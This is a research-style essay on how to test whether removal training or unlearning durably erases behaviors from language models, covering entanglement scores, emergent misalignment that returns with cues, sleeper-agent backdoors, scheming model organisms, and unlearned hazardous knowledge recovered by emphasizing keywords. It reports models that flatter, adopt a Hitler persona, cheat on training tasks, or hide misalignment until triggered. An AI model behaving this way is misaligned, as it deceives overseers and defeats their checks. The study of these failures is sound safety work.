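Before removal training begins, the evaluator decides which properties of the input to vary, such as wording, topic, conversation style and the length of the interaction. Length matters because a model that behaves well in one short reply may not do so after an hour of work with tools. The results are easier to interpret if the prompts come in matched pairs that differ in only one property. The evaluator then measures the behavior on every set of prompts, before and after removal and in the control.

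Suppose a model flatters people, and the evaluator trains this out of it using short conversations about poems. The results might look like this:

| Test inputs | Flattery before removal | Flattery after removal | Control | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, same wording | 80% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Poems, new wording | 78% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Business plans | 60% | 32% | 4% | 50% |
| Tenth turn of a conversation | 50% | 27% | 4% | 50% |

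The last column is the rate after removal divided by the rate before, with the control's rate subtracted from both. The average rate after removal is about 18 percent, which describes none of the four rows well. The individual rows show that the training worked on poems, carried over to new wording, and only half worked elsewhere.

Choosing the shifts in input and context in advance matters because almost any model will misbehave on some prompt. An evaluator who keeps rewording prompts until the behavior appears will conclude that every behavior survived. Searching for the worst prompt makes sense for a developer about to release a model, but comparing behaviors requires giving each one the same number of attempts.

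Testers can easily forget to measure a behavior on the new inputs before trying to remove it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The assumption showed up on prompts like those its makers had used, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding, but not on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Only 57 of 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal the assumption. Even on those, the trained model and the original each assumed a female user in fewer than 7 percent of responses, with no significant difference. A larger run on 513 prompts, picked from nearly 20,000, gave the same result. If someone had tried to remove the assumption and then tested only on WildChat, the removal would have looked completely successful regardless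 of its actual effect.

Grading in that experiment was also inconsistent. One judge model marked the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female reader in one travel article, but not in another with nearly the same sentence. A judge may be more reliable on some kinds of input than on others, which could make the behavior appear to differ between contexts when it doesn't. Checking a few responses by hand from every set of prompts, not just the original one, would help catch this.

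### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make it broadly misaligned, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three common countermeasures and found that after each one, a model could look fine on standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data.

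The countermeasure closest to removal was further training on good data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent. The effect is real but small. With 100 answers to each question from each of three training runs, 0.41 percent is roughly ten bad answers in 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none.

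The Python instruction made a much larger difference when models trained on good and bad data mixed from the start. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time without the instruction and 22.3 percent of the time with it. Mixing is a way to prevent misalignment, not to remove it, so these figures don't measure durability under later training. They do show that a single set of test questions can badly understate misalignment.

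Another of their experiments is a good model for designing input shifts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They wrote each standard question in two versions, one ordinary and one about fish or the sea. The model gave misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7 percent of the time, and never to the same remark about a road trip. The two versions differ only in topic, so the topic must be responsible for the difference in answers.

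A change in the kind of task can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Misalignment vanished from chat-like tests, which resembled the safety training, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

The cues that bring a behavior back can be hard to guess. The third countermeasure, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look expected, in the hope that the model won't show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that leads a model to adopt Hitler's persona when a question asks for a certain answer format. In that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time, while most inoculated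 models did so at most 1 percent of the time. But the rate rose to nearly 100 percent when the prompt included the inoculation instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and it was also substantial when the prompt included the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

The inoculated models also behaved differently from one another, although only the random seed of their training varied. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never named Hitler and others named him 90 percent of the time. One model's profile may therefore be a poor guide to the next one's, so an evaluator comparing behaviors should repeat each removal several times.

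A developer who doesn't know which training examples caused a behavior is unlikely to think of the cue that triggers it. Researchers who planted the behavior themselves know what data they used, so they can test inputs that resemble the planting data, inputs that resemble the removal data, and inputs that resemble neither.

### Forgotten facts and emphasized keywords

A small change of wording can be enough to recover knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, took questions that a model had answered correctly before unlearning and deleted one token at a time to find which tokens the correct answer depended on. They then asked the unlearned model the same question, adding a sentence at the end that named those tokens, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern". The table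 gives the average share of supposedly forgotten answers that came back, across six unlearning methods. The last column is for an alternative that leaves the question unchanged and samples many answers.

| Forgotten material | Emphasizing keywords | Sampling many answers |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 51.2% | 33.8% |
| Harry Potter books | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| Hazardous biology (multiple choice) | 54.4% | 31.3% |

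Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning often works by making the model disregard the important words in a question, and that the knowledge is still there. This probably holds for much of the news and the books. The biology figure is harder to interpret, because they tried different subsets of the keywords and a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck. They compared the results with another way of questioning the same model, not with a model that had never learned the facts, so this doesn't show how much luck contributed.

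### Does entanglement predict what leaks?

An entanglement score would be more useful if it predicted which facts a change of wording will bring back. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using the Harry Potter books and facts about United States senators from 2000 to 2010.

They build a network of names for each subject, linking people, places and things that appear together in the source texts. A few of the most prominent names serve as anchors. The score for a prompt is

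score = sum over the names in the prompt of (times mentioned × 0.85^links)

where "links" is the number of steps from that name to the nearest anchor. If Harry Potter is an anchor, a prompt that mentions him twice, and once mentions a character two links away, scores 2 + 0.85², or about 2.72. Shah and colleagues do not look inside the model to compute this. The score measures how well connected a prompt's contents are in the source texts, and they assume that the model's knowledge has a similar structure. It also rises with every extra name in the prompt.

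They started with 300 direct questions about each subject. They took the Harry Potter questions from Eldan and Russinovich (2023) and wrote the senator questions themselves. GPT-4 then rephrased each question in three other styles: an emotional appeal, a logical argument and an appeal to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm ..."). They tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on all the versions, before and after two kinds of unlearning. The first, WHP, trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. The second, GA+KL, uses gradient ascent to make the facts less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text.

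| State of the model | Correlation between score and factual recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Prompts with high scores leaked more after WHP and less after GA+KL. This reversal occurred with all four models and both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. This is plausible, but they did not trace any parameters to check it. If the reversal holds up, a developer cannot predict from the score alone which facts will leak, because that depends on the unlearning method. The correlations are also modest, with the score accounting for between 2 and 11 percent of the variation in recall after unlearning.

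The positive correlation after WHP may not reflect durability. Suppose a model knows 80 percent of well-connected facts and 40 percent of the rest, and unlearning halves both figures. The well-connected facts still leak twice as often, even though the same share of each group survived. Something like this probably happened here, since the correlation existed before unlearning. In the largest model, WHP lowered recall about senators only from 55.5 to 50.6 percent, so most of what leaked was knowledge that unlearning had barely affected. Comparing the share of each group that survived would avoid this problem.

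Shah and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, because recall changed when they rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score:

| Change to the prompts | Recall after WHP | Recall after GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low score | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Lower a high score | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

However, the rewriting changed the content of the prompts as well as the score. In one example, "the bill" that Ted Kennedy voted against became the 2003 Medicare act, and the new version named three other senators who opposed it. These details give the model more information to use, whether or not the facts are entangled. The judge instruction printed in the paper also covers only what share of a response is factual, and it doesn't include the question or the correct answer. The tested model could therefore score well by repeating true details from the prompt.

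Two of the results after GA+KL are hard to reconcile with a negative correlation between score and recall. Before rewriting, recall was higher for the high-scoring prompts (0.37) than for the low-scoring ones (0.13). Appeals to authority, which had the highest average score of the four styles, also produced more recall than direct questions for every model and subject, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The negative correlation also appears within each style, so style may have a separate effect in the opposite direction. Even so, the evidence for a causal reversal is weaker than the correlations suggest.

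Finally, they trained classifiers to predict recall before unlearning. AUC, the usual measure of such a classifier, is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.834 on new prompts from the same two subjects. A simpler one fell to 0.69 when they trained it on Harry Potter and tested it on senators, and to 0.65 the other way around. The classifiers also used the model's size, the subject, the style of the prompt and whether the model had gone through unlearning. All of these affect recall, so 0.834 overstates what the entanglement score contributes.

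### A shared direction and a shared scale

Changing the topic can show whether training has removed a general disposition or only one instance of it. Nadaf tried to prevent the general tendency while keeping the narrow one. As a Qwen model learned to give bad advice, Nadaf filtered out the part of its activity at three layers that lay along the persona subspace, a small set of directions that separates reckless speakers from cautious ones. Nadaf then switched the filter off and tested the model.

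The filter reduced the share of misaligned answers to questions outside the training topic from 27.7 percent to zero. Filtering out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. But narrow adherence, the rate at which the model gave bad advice on its training topic, also fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had decided beforehand that a drop of more than 5 percentage points would count as a failure.

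Nadaf explains that this doesn't prove the broad and narrow behaviors are inseparable, because both measures come from the same scale. A judge model gave each answer an alignment score from 0 to 100. An answer outside the training topic counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30, while narrow adherence used a cut-off of 50 on answers about the training topic. The filter raised the average alignment score by about 59 points, and any intervention that raises scores that much on both kinds of answers will push both measures toward zero, whatever happens inside the model.

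The control runs are inconclusive. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same filter, but for that model adherence means scoring high on alignment, so the filter could only help. The random filter preserved both the bad advice and the broad misalignment. Alignment did not improve greatly in any run where the narrow behavior survived.

There are at least two explanations. Reckless financial advice may be part of the broader disposition, so that removing the disposition necessarily removes the advice too. Or the filter may have left the model unable to portray a bad character of any kind. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the filtered model to play such characters and grading the result on a scale that doesn't depend on alignment, which Nadaf did not do. A study of durability should score the narrow behavior by its content. For example,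 a grader could count how often the model recommends putting all of one's savings into a single stock, without judging how aligned the answer is.

The filter's effect also depended on when Nadaf applied it. When he applied it only while a finished model was answering, it removed about 36 percent of the misalignment. The subspace was needed for the disposition to form during training, but the disposition could mostly appear without it afterward.

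Nadaf also edited the weights of a finished model to clear the subspace, then added the persona direction back into its activations in increasing doses. This tests for suppression without retraining. If the edit had removed the disposition, restoring the preference for misaligned answers should have taken a larger dose than in the unedited model, but it took the same dose. A prompt like those used for inoculation also restored the preference, though Nadaf tried this at only one dose.

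### Breadth and durability

A behavior's breadth is the range of situations in which it appears, and its durability is how well it withstands training. The experiments above give little support to the idea that broad behaviors are also durable. In the insecure-code models, training on ordinary chat almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and the remaining misalignment appeared mostly on prompts that looked like code. Merging models likewise removed broad misalignment before it removed narrow bad advice.

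One reason is that training acts on what the model does during training. A model that flatters everyone will also flatter people in the training conversations, where it can be corrected. A backdoor that depends on a rare code word will not appear in those conversations, so there is nothing to correct. A rare trigger protects a backdoor only partly, though, because untargeted training removed many backdoors without showing the model their triggers.

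Breadth can also mean either the range of situations in which a behavior appears or the range of things the model does in them, and the two are easy to confuse. The fish-recipe model misbehaved in few situations, but in those it did much more than suggest poisonous food. Dubiński and colleagues found that a cue generally brings back the whole range of bad behavior, including deception and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to the training data.

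A behavior that appears only with a narrow trigger can still be entangled with the model's normal functions. Lasnier and colleagues (2026), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, studied backdoors that make a model switch languages. They found that the attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the model's output language.

A behavior's raw rate after removal depends on both how widespread it was before and how much of it survived. Suppose one behavior appears in 80 percent of a model's conversations before removal and 4 percent afterward. Another appears only in the 1 percent of conversations that contain a trigger. When the trigger is present, the behavior appears every time before removal and 90 percent of the time afterward. In everyday use after removal, the first behavior is more than four times as common as the second (4 percent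 of conversations against 0.9 percent). But its rate is only 5 percent of what it was before removal, compared with 90 percent for the second.

An entanglement score could mislead in the same way. Examples of a broad behavior come from many subjects, so the internal activity they produce will probably overlap with that of many abilities, and the score will be high. If the evaluator then measures durability by how often each behavior still appears in everyday use, the score may seem to predict durability when it only reflects breadth. An evaluator who records each behavior's breadth before removal can check whether the score still predicts survival among behaviors that started out equally broad.

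## Choosing the outcome that the score should predict

The best test of an entanglement score is whether it predicts how much ability a model has lost by the time training reduces the behavior to a fixed rate. Entanglement relates a behavior to the model's other abilities, and this loss at a fixed rate is the only candidate outcome that measures both. The amount of training needed to reduce the behavior, how fast the model relearns it, and whether it persists on new inputs are better suited to testing other claims, some of which matter more to developers.

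### What moves each outcome

Removal difficulty combines training and lost ability, but the two have different causes, so the table separates them.

| Outcome | Main cause | Prediction for a more entangled behavior | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability lost at a fixed level of removal | Removal training changes structure that other abilities use | More loss | Learning rate, removal data, choice of ability tests |
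| Training needed to reach that level | How strongly the training opposes the behavior, and how firmly the model learned it | More training, if it keeps using the shared structure in the old way | Learning rate, how the behavior was planted, familiarity from pretraining |
| Speed of relearning | What removal left in the weights, and how easy the behavior is to learn | Probably faster | Removal method, wording of the retraining data |
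| Survival on new inputs | How far the removal training generalizes | Unclear | The behavior's breadth, cues in the prompt, range of the removal data |

The prediction for relearning is weak because entanglement could either speed it up or slow it down. Repairing the shared structure can bring a behavior back, but a long removal can move the weights far enough to delay its return.

Even the direction of the relationship between a behavior's entanglement score and its survival on new inputs is a guess. If a behavior relies on structure that the model uses everywhere, removing it in one setting might remove it in others. But the behavior might just as easily survive in settings where that structure has a different function.

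The same behaviors can therefore rank differently depending on the outcome chosen. Suppose removing a habit of flattery takes 100 training examples and lowers the model's mathematics score by 12 percent, while removing a backdoor takes 3,000 examples and lowers the score by 1 percent. The backdoor is more durable if the evaluator counts examples, but measuring lost ability reverses the ranking.

Difficulty of removal and speed of return also give conflicting results in real cases. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, training the model to talk like a pirate stopped some backdoors that helpfulness training had left in place, but those backdoors came back when further training made the model speak normally again. A behavior can also return quickly because the removal method was shallow, regardless of how entangled the behavior was in the original model.

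Even for a single behavior, more training can come with less loss of old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low learning rates can reduce this loss during fine-tuning but require many more steps.

### The case for lost ability

A behavior can take a long time to remove for reasons unrelated to sharing, for example because the model had already learned something similar. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an instruction-trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on chemistry text. They measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. Its predictions worsened least on the examples that the base model had predicted best before any instruction training. This also held within individual sources of data, so differences between sources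 don't explain it. In their main experiments, the researchers mixed some of the later training data into pretraining and found that this made what the model learned more robust to later fine-tuning.

A disposition such as flattery, which is common in human writing, could be durable for the same reason. It might also get a high entanglement score because it appears in so many kinds of text. The score would then predict how much training is needed to remove the disposition, even if sharing had no effect on that amount. Familiarity could also affect how much ability is lost, though less directly, since a longer training run is more likely to do damage.

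Comparing models at a fixed level of removal also keeps differences in speed from being mistaken for differences in damage. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, faced a similar problem in comparing ways to train a network on one task and then another. After a given number of steps, a network trained with a slow method may have forgotten little of the first task only because it has learned little of the second. They therefore recorded how much each network had forgotten when it first reached a given improvement on the second task. A removal study can likewise measure the damage to each model when the behavior has first dropped by a given amount.

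The level of forgetting needs an upper limit. Wybitul and colleagues, who found that more entangled Wikipedia models lost more at the same level, stopped each run once the model predicted biology text slightly worse than a model trained without biology. They reasoned that any further rise in the loss on that text reflects damage to the model, not removal of knowledge. For a planted disposition, the equivalent limit is the rate at which the same model shows the behavior when it hasn't been planted.

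A serious objection is that two behaviors that occur at the same rate may not have been removed equally deeply. A method that suppresses a behavior might reach the target rate with almost no loss of ability, even if the behavior is heavily entangled. In the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, the methods that best resisted relearning also left the lowest accuracy on new images. An evaluator who used different methods for different behaviors could therefore mistake shallow removal for low entanglement. Using one method for every behavior helps, as does testing each model for relearning afterward, but neither guarantees that the method removes every behavior equally deeply.

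The ability tests also have to match the score. If the score compares flattery with mathematics, the tests should measure mathematical ability. A decline in poetry writing would be weak evidence for or against the score.

### Claims that need a different outcome

A developer with a fixed budget may care most about how much training it takes to remove a behavior. The right primary outcome for predicting this is the number of examples or the computing time. Both depend on the learning rate and other settings, but the developer has to choose those settings anyway, and the evaluator can use the same ones.

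The amount of training also bears on whether a bad disposition would survive a model's normal development. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AIs taking misaligned actions, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning for capabilities. This made the model less aligned in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the training in reasoning. Because that later training was meant to build ability, the result is direct evidence about survival under ordinary development. It would be poor evidence about entanglement, since the disposition may have faded just because the documents had instilled it only weakly.

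The same doubt affects claims about scheming. Redwood Research notes that researchers can sometimes detect or remove the misalignment in model organisms very easily. Real scheming may be harder to train away, because the model organisms may be shallow in a way that it would not be. Redwood Research therefore proposes practicing on deeply ingrained behaviors, which need not look like misbehavior. It would make sense to measure how much ordinary training such a behavior survives, and to report how much ability the model loses as well, to test whether entanglement explains the behavior's persistence.

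Relearning speed should be the primary outcome when people outside the company can fine-tune the model, either because its weights are public or because the company sells fine-tuning as a service. A user who restores a dangerous skill with 50 examples is equally dangerous whether the skill was hidden in the weights or the model learned it afresh, so raw speed is the right measure of this risk. Comparing it with the speed of a control model never trained on the behavior shows how much of the risk better removal could prevent. The retraining data should resemble what outsiders would use. Someone trying to restore the behavior would use examples of it, while an ordinary customer would use data for an unrelated task.

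If a company wants to claim that a model with fixed weights is safe to release, the most relevant outcome is whether the behavior survives on new inputs, because users will supply inputs that the removal training never covered.

### Why more sharing may not mean more durability

When ordinary training shares structure with a behavior, it can reinforce the behavior or overwrite it. Durability may therefore increase with entanglement over part of the range and decrease over the rest. Researchers studying catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, have examined this for years by varying how similar the new task is to the old one.

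Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, began with two results that seemed to conflict. An image classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less if it then learned another pair of objects than if it learned a pair of animals. But when a classifier first learned two animals and two objects together, later training on a pair from one group harmed its performance on that group more than on the other. Their explanation was that the first classifier had not been trained to represent animals and objects differently, so its representations of animals still overlapped with those of the objects it had learned, whereas the second had learned to represent the two groups differently.

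They backed this up with a simplified model in which only the network's last layer keeps learning. One training step can change the output on an old example by at most

step size × overlap × error

where overlap is how similar the old example's features are to those of the new training data, and error is how strongly the new data push the outputs to change. Without overlap, nothing is forgotten. If the new task is the same as the old one, the overlap is large but there is almost no error left to correct, so again little is forgotten.

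As a rough illustration, let the overlap be s and the error be 1 − s. Their product is 0.09 when s is 0.1, 0.25 when s is 0.5, and 0.09 when s is 0.9. Across these three cases, the correlation between s and the product is zero, even though s determines the product. When Ramasesh and colleagues blended data from the old task with data from a dissimilar new one in varying proportions, their classifiers also forgot most at intermediate blends.

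Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak in small networks trained on two tasks whose similarity they controlled. They also varied the similarity of the features separately from the similarity of the readouts, which combine features into an answer. For example, sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into low and high could use the same features with different readouts. The worst forgetting during training was mildest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training was mildest when both features and readouts were identical.

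Later theory has made the peak look less general. It depends partly on specialization, in which individual units each take over one feature of a task. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that specialized networks have the peak, while in unspecialized ones forgetting falls steadily as similarity rises. Marchetta and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the peak in networks that had not yet specialized and a steady fall in those that had. Some of this disagreement may come from measurement, because Marchetta and colleagues measured forgetting at the end of training in the networks that had not yet specialized, but at matched improvement on the new task in the specialized ones.

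Other work has found either no peak or a relation that depends on the whole sequence of tasks. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily as the final task in a sequence shared fewer classes with the first. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) gives a mathematical example with four tasks, two of which use features unrelated to those of the other two. Making the related pair less similar reduced forgetting, the opposite of what happened with only two tasks.

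### Later tests in language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on sequences of tasks. They represented each task by a function vector, the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads that matter most when a model performs the task from examples in its prompt. Models forgot an old task more when its vector was less similar to the new task's vector. Jiang and colleagues contrast this result with the earlier work on image classifiers.

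Similarity in the last layer's activity was only loosely related to forgetting in these models. Entanglement scores often use that layer, so they may predict forgetting poorly, although they could still predict damage during targeted removal. The models also retained much of the forgotten skill. When Jiang and colleagues added a task's original function vector back into the network, performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, rose by 7.3 points on average. They concluded that new functions had overshadowed the old ones without overwriting them.

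Safety training showed the opposite pattern. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models became much easier to trick into harmful answers when the fine-tuning data resembled their safety training data, even if the new data were harmless. Dissimilar data weakened the safeguards less. Perhaps the similar data activated the same structure as the safety examples but trained the model only to be helpful. The two studies measured similarity differently and looked at different behaviors, so they don't settle whether similarity helps or harms in general.

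*Collaborative Parameter Learning* examines how learning new questions can both help and hurt a model's performance on old ones. For each weight, the researchers multiplied the gradient from questions the model already answered correctly by the gradient from questions it was about to learn. A positive product means that learning the new questions through that weight also helps with the old ones. In a small Qwen model tested on MMLU, about 48 percent of the weights had positive products and 52 percent had negative ones. The positive products summed to 692 and the negative ones to −1,851, so the net effect was forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model 168 new questions and made it forget 188 old ones. When the researchers updated only the weights with positive products, the model learned the same number and forgot none. This required all the old questions during training, but it shows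 that sharing weights did not by itself make forgetting unavoidable.

This work mostly concerns untargeted training, where a very similar new task may simply reinforce the old behavior. Removal training deliberately works against the behavior, so the error in the illustration above no longer shrinks to zero as overlap grows, and the expected damage keeps rising. This is another reason to prefer lost ability as the outcome, since the hypothesis predicts more firmly which way it will change. The prediction can still fail if the removal data also train the abilities that share structure with the behavior.

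### A decision rule

Before training starts, the evaluator should write down the claim the experiment is meant to support and name one primary outcome. For a claim about entanglement, that outcome should be the ability lost at a fixed level of removal. The evaluator should also record that level, the ability tests, the time of measurement and the expected direction. If the experiment includes untargeted training, they should record whether they expect durability to rise steadily with the score or dip in the middle, and they should report a plot as well as a correlation.

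Choosing the outcome after seeing the results makes a false success much more likely. If a useless score has a 5 percent chance of appearing to predict any one outcome, it has about a 19 percent chance of appearing to predict at least one of four independent outcomes. The real figure is probably somewhat lower because the outcomes are related.

The evaluator should still measure and publish the other three outcomes. If the score fails to predict lost ability but closely tracks relearning speed, it has failed the test of entanglement, and its link with relearning is a hypothesis to test on a new set of behaviors.

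## What experiments show when scores are compared with outcomes

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published the first study of why some forget sets are harder to unlearn than others, and entanglement was one of the two factors they examined. They varied which photographs trained image classifiers had to forget, which tests the effect of entanglement only indirectly. In 2026, Wybitul and colleagues tested it more directly by keeping the forgetting task the same and varying the model, while Cheng and colleagues scored individual examples. In all three experiments, higher entanglement scores were associated with worse unlearning, but other factors could explain part of each result.

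### Varying the images to forget

Zhao and colleagues tested up to eight unlearning methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are datasets of small photographs. For each classifier, they chose three forget sets of 3,000 images, with low, medium and high Entanglement Scores. For each forget set, they also retrained a model from scratch without those images to show the result of perfect unlearning.

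Their outcome measure, which they call tug-of-war, is how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one. It uses the gap between the two models' accuracies on the forget set, on the retain set and on a test set of new images:

tug-of-war = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

A perfect match with the retrained model gives a tug-of-war score of 1. The SalUn method finds the weights most relevant to the forget set and trains them on wrong labels. On the most entangled CIFAR-10 set, the unlearned model got 40.7 percent of the forget set right, almost 100 percent of the retain set and 81.3 percent of the test set. The retrained model got 77.3, 100 and 83.7 percent. The gaps are 0.366, 0 and 0.024. Subtracting each from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.634 × 1 × 0.976, or about 0.62. Tug-of-war penalizes forgetting too much as well as too little, and SalUn scored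 badly here because it made the model forget too much.

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement Score | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.3% |
| Tug-of-war with no unlearning at all | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Tug-of-war after fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Tug-of-war after SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
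| Tug-of-war after SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Tug-of-war after training on random labels | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

In all three collections, every method did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement one. Zhao and colleagues concluded that entanglement makes unlearning harder.

But tug-of-war also fell for the original model, which had not unlearned anything. That model classified every image in all three forget sets correctly. Without having trained on those images, the retrained model still recognized 95 percent of the low set but only 77 percent of the high set. The gap between the two models therefore grew from about 5 points to 23, and tug-of-war fell with it. On Tiny-ImageNet, the original model's tug-of-war fell even further, from 0.92 to 0.38 in one of the two network designs.

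How Zhao and colleagues chose the images probably explains this. The low-entanglement set held the images farthest from the center of all the data, and a trained classifier is likely to place such images firmly in one class. Images near the center are more likely to be ambiguous or unusual, and a model often classifies these correctly only because it has memorized them.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements support this reading. They define an example's memorization as the chance that a model gets it right after training on it, minus the chance when it was left out of training. On CIFAR-10, average memorization was 0.08 in the low-entanglement set, 0.13 in the medium set and 0.39 in the high set. They point out that each set contained images with every level of memorization, but the most entangled set was by far the most memorized. In a separate experiment, they found that memorized images are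 harder for most methods to unlearn. The tug-of-war results therefore don't show how much of the difficulty came from entanglement and how much from memorization.

Accuracy on the test set is a better guide to collateral damage, because its images are the same in every comparison. Compared with retraining, seven of the eight methods lost more test accuracy when forgetting the high set than when forgetting the low one. Fine-tuning on the retain set, for instance, lost 3.9 points for the high set and 0.9 for the low set. SalUn was the exception, losing 2.4 points for the high set and 8.2 for the low set. These results support the hypothesis only weakly. Most methods had only three runs, and the uncertainty in each accuracy was often several points. The methods also had more to remove from the high set, since matching the retrained model meant lowering accuracy on the forget set by 23 points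 instead of 5. More removal might do more damage even if entanglement had no effect.

Zhao and colleagues suggested that methods that use wrong labels did poorly because teaching the model a wrong label for a forgotten image also makes it mislabel close neighbors in the retain set. Random labels did some damage of this kind, lowering accuracy on the retain set to 91.9 percent when the forget set was highly entangled. But SalUn left that accuracy at almost 100 percent, so the mechanism can't explain its low tug-of-war score.

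Raw Entanglement Scores aren't comparable across different ways of dividing the data, and comparing them can mislead. In the memorization experiment, the most memorized CIFAR-10 images were the hardest to unlearn for most methods, yet they had the lowest score of the three memorization groups. The least memorized images scored thirteen times as high as the "high entanglement" set, but fine-tuning did slightly better on them, with a tug-of-war score of 0.93, compared with 0.91 on the "high entanglement" set.

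To improve unlearning, Zhao and colleagues split a mixed forget set into three groups by memorization, left the least memorized group alone, and used a different method on each of the other two. On CIFAR-10, this raised the tug-of-war score to 0.965, from 0.849 for the best of the four methods they applied to the whole set at once. They left splitting by entanglement to future work.

### Where the damage falls

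A single score for a whole forget set can't show which other examples the model will perform worse on after unlearning. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) kept the model and the forget set fixed and tested whether performance fell more on images closer to the forget set. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and made it unlearn half of the couch images. They then scored every other image by the cosine similarity between its internal representation and the average representation of the unlearned couch images.

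Images with higher cosines differed more from what a retrained model would predict, in both the retain set and the test set. Averages over all the images hid most of this damage, as these accuracies show:

| | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
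| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 50.2% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images and adjusts them to match. It made the model fail on a quarter of the couches it was supposed to keep, but barely lowered accuracy across all the retained images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so only about 250 couches were left among nearly 50,000 images, and a 25-point loss on them lowers the overall average by about an eighth of a point. An evaluator who tests only general ability could easily miss damage like this.

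Dolgova and Stich also derived the pattern mathematically for a simple case, in which gradient ascent removes one example from a linear regression. The extra error on a retained example, compared with retraining, is approximately

(x · f)² × c

where x and f are the representations of the retained and forgotten examples, and c is the same for every retained example. If one retained example has an inner product of 0.8 with the forgotten one and another has 0.2, the first will suffer 16 times as much extra error.

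The last row of the table comes from a method Dolgova and Stich designed, which replaces random labels with the predictions of a small model trained only on the retained images nearest to the forgotten ones. This cut the loss on retained couches from 11.4 points with random labels to 2.2, though the model did worse on new couches. Both methods started from the same model, so the entanglement was also the same. The removal method therefore affects how much damage is done, though entanglement may determine which examples are vulnerable to it.

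*What Should LLMs Forget* reports a similar pattern in a language model, but that result is harder to interpret. The experiment compared the answers after unlearning with the original model's answers, not a retrained model's, so it can't separate real damage from changes that perfect unlearning would also cause. Neither experiment shows that a model with a higher overall score will suffer more total damage. Testing that requires models that differ in entanglement.

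### Varying the model

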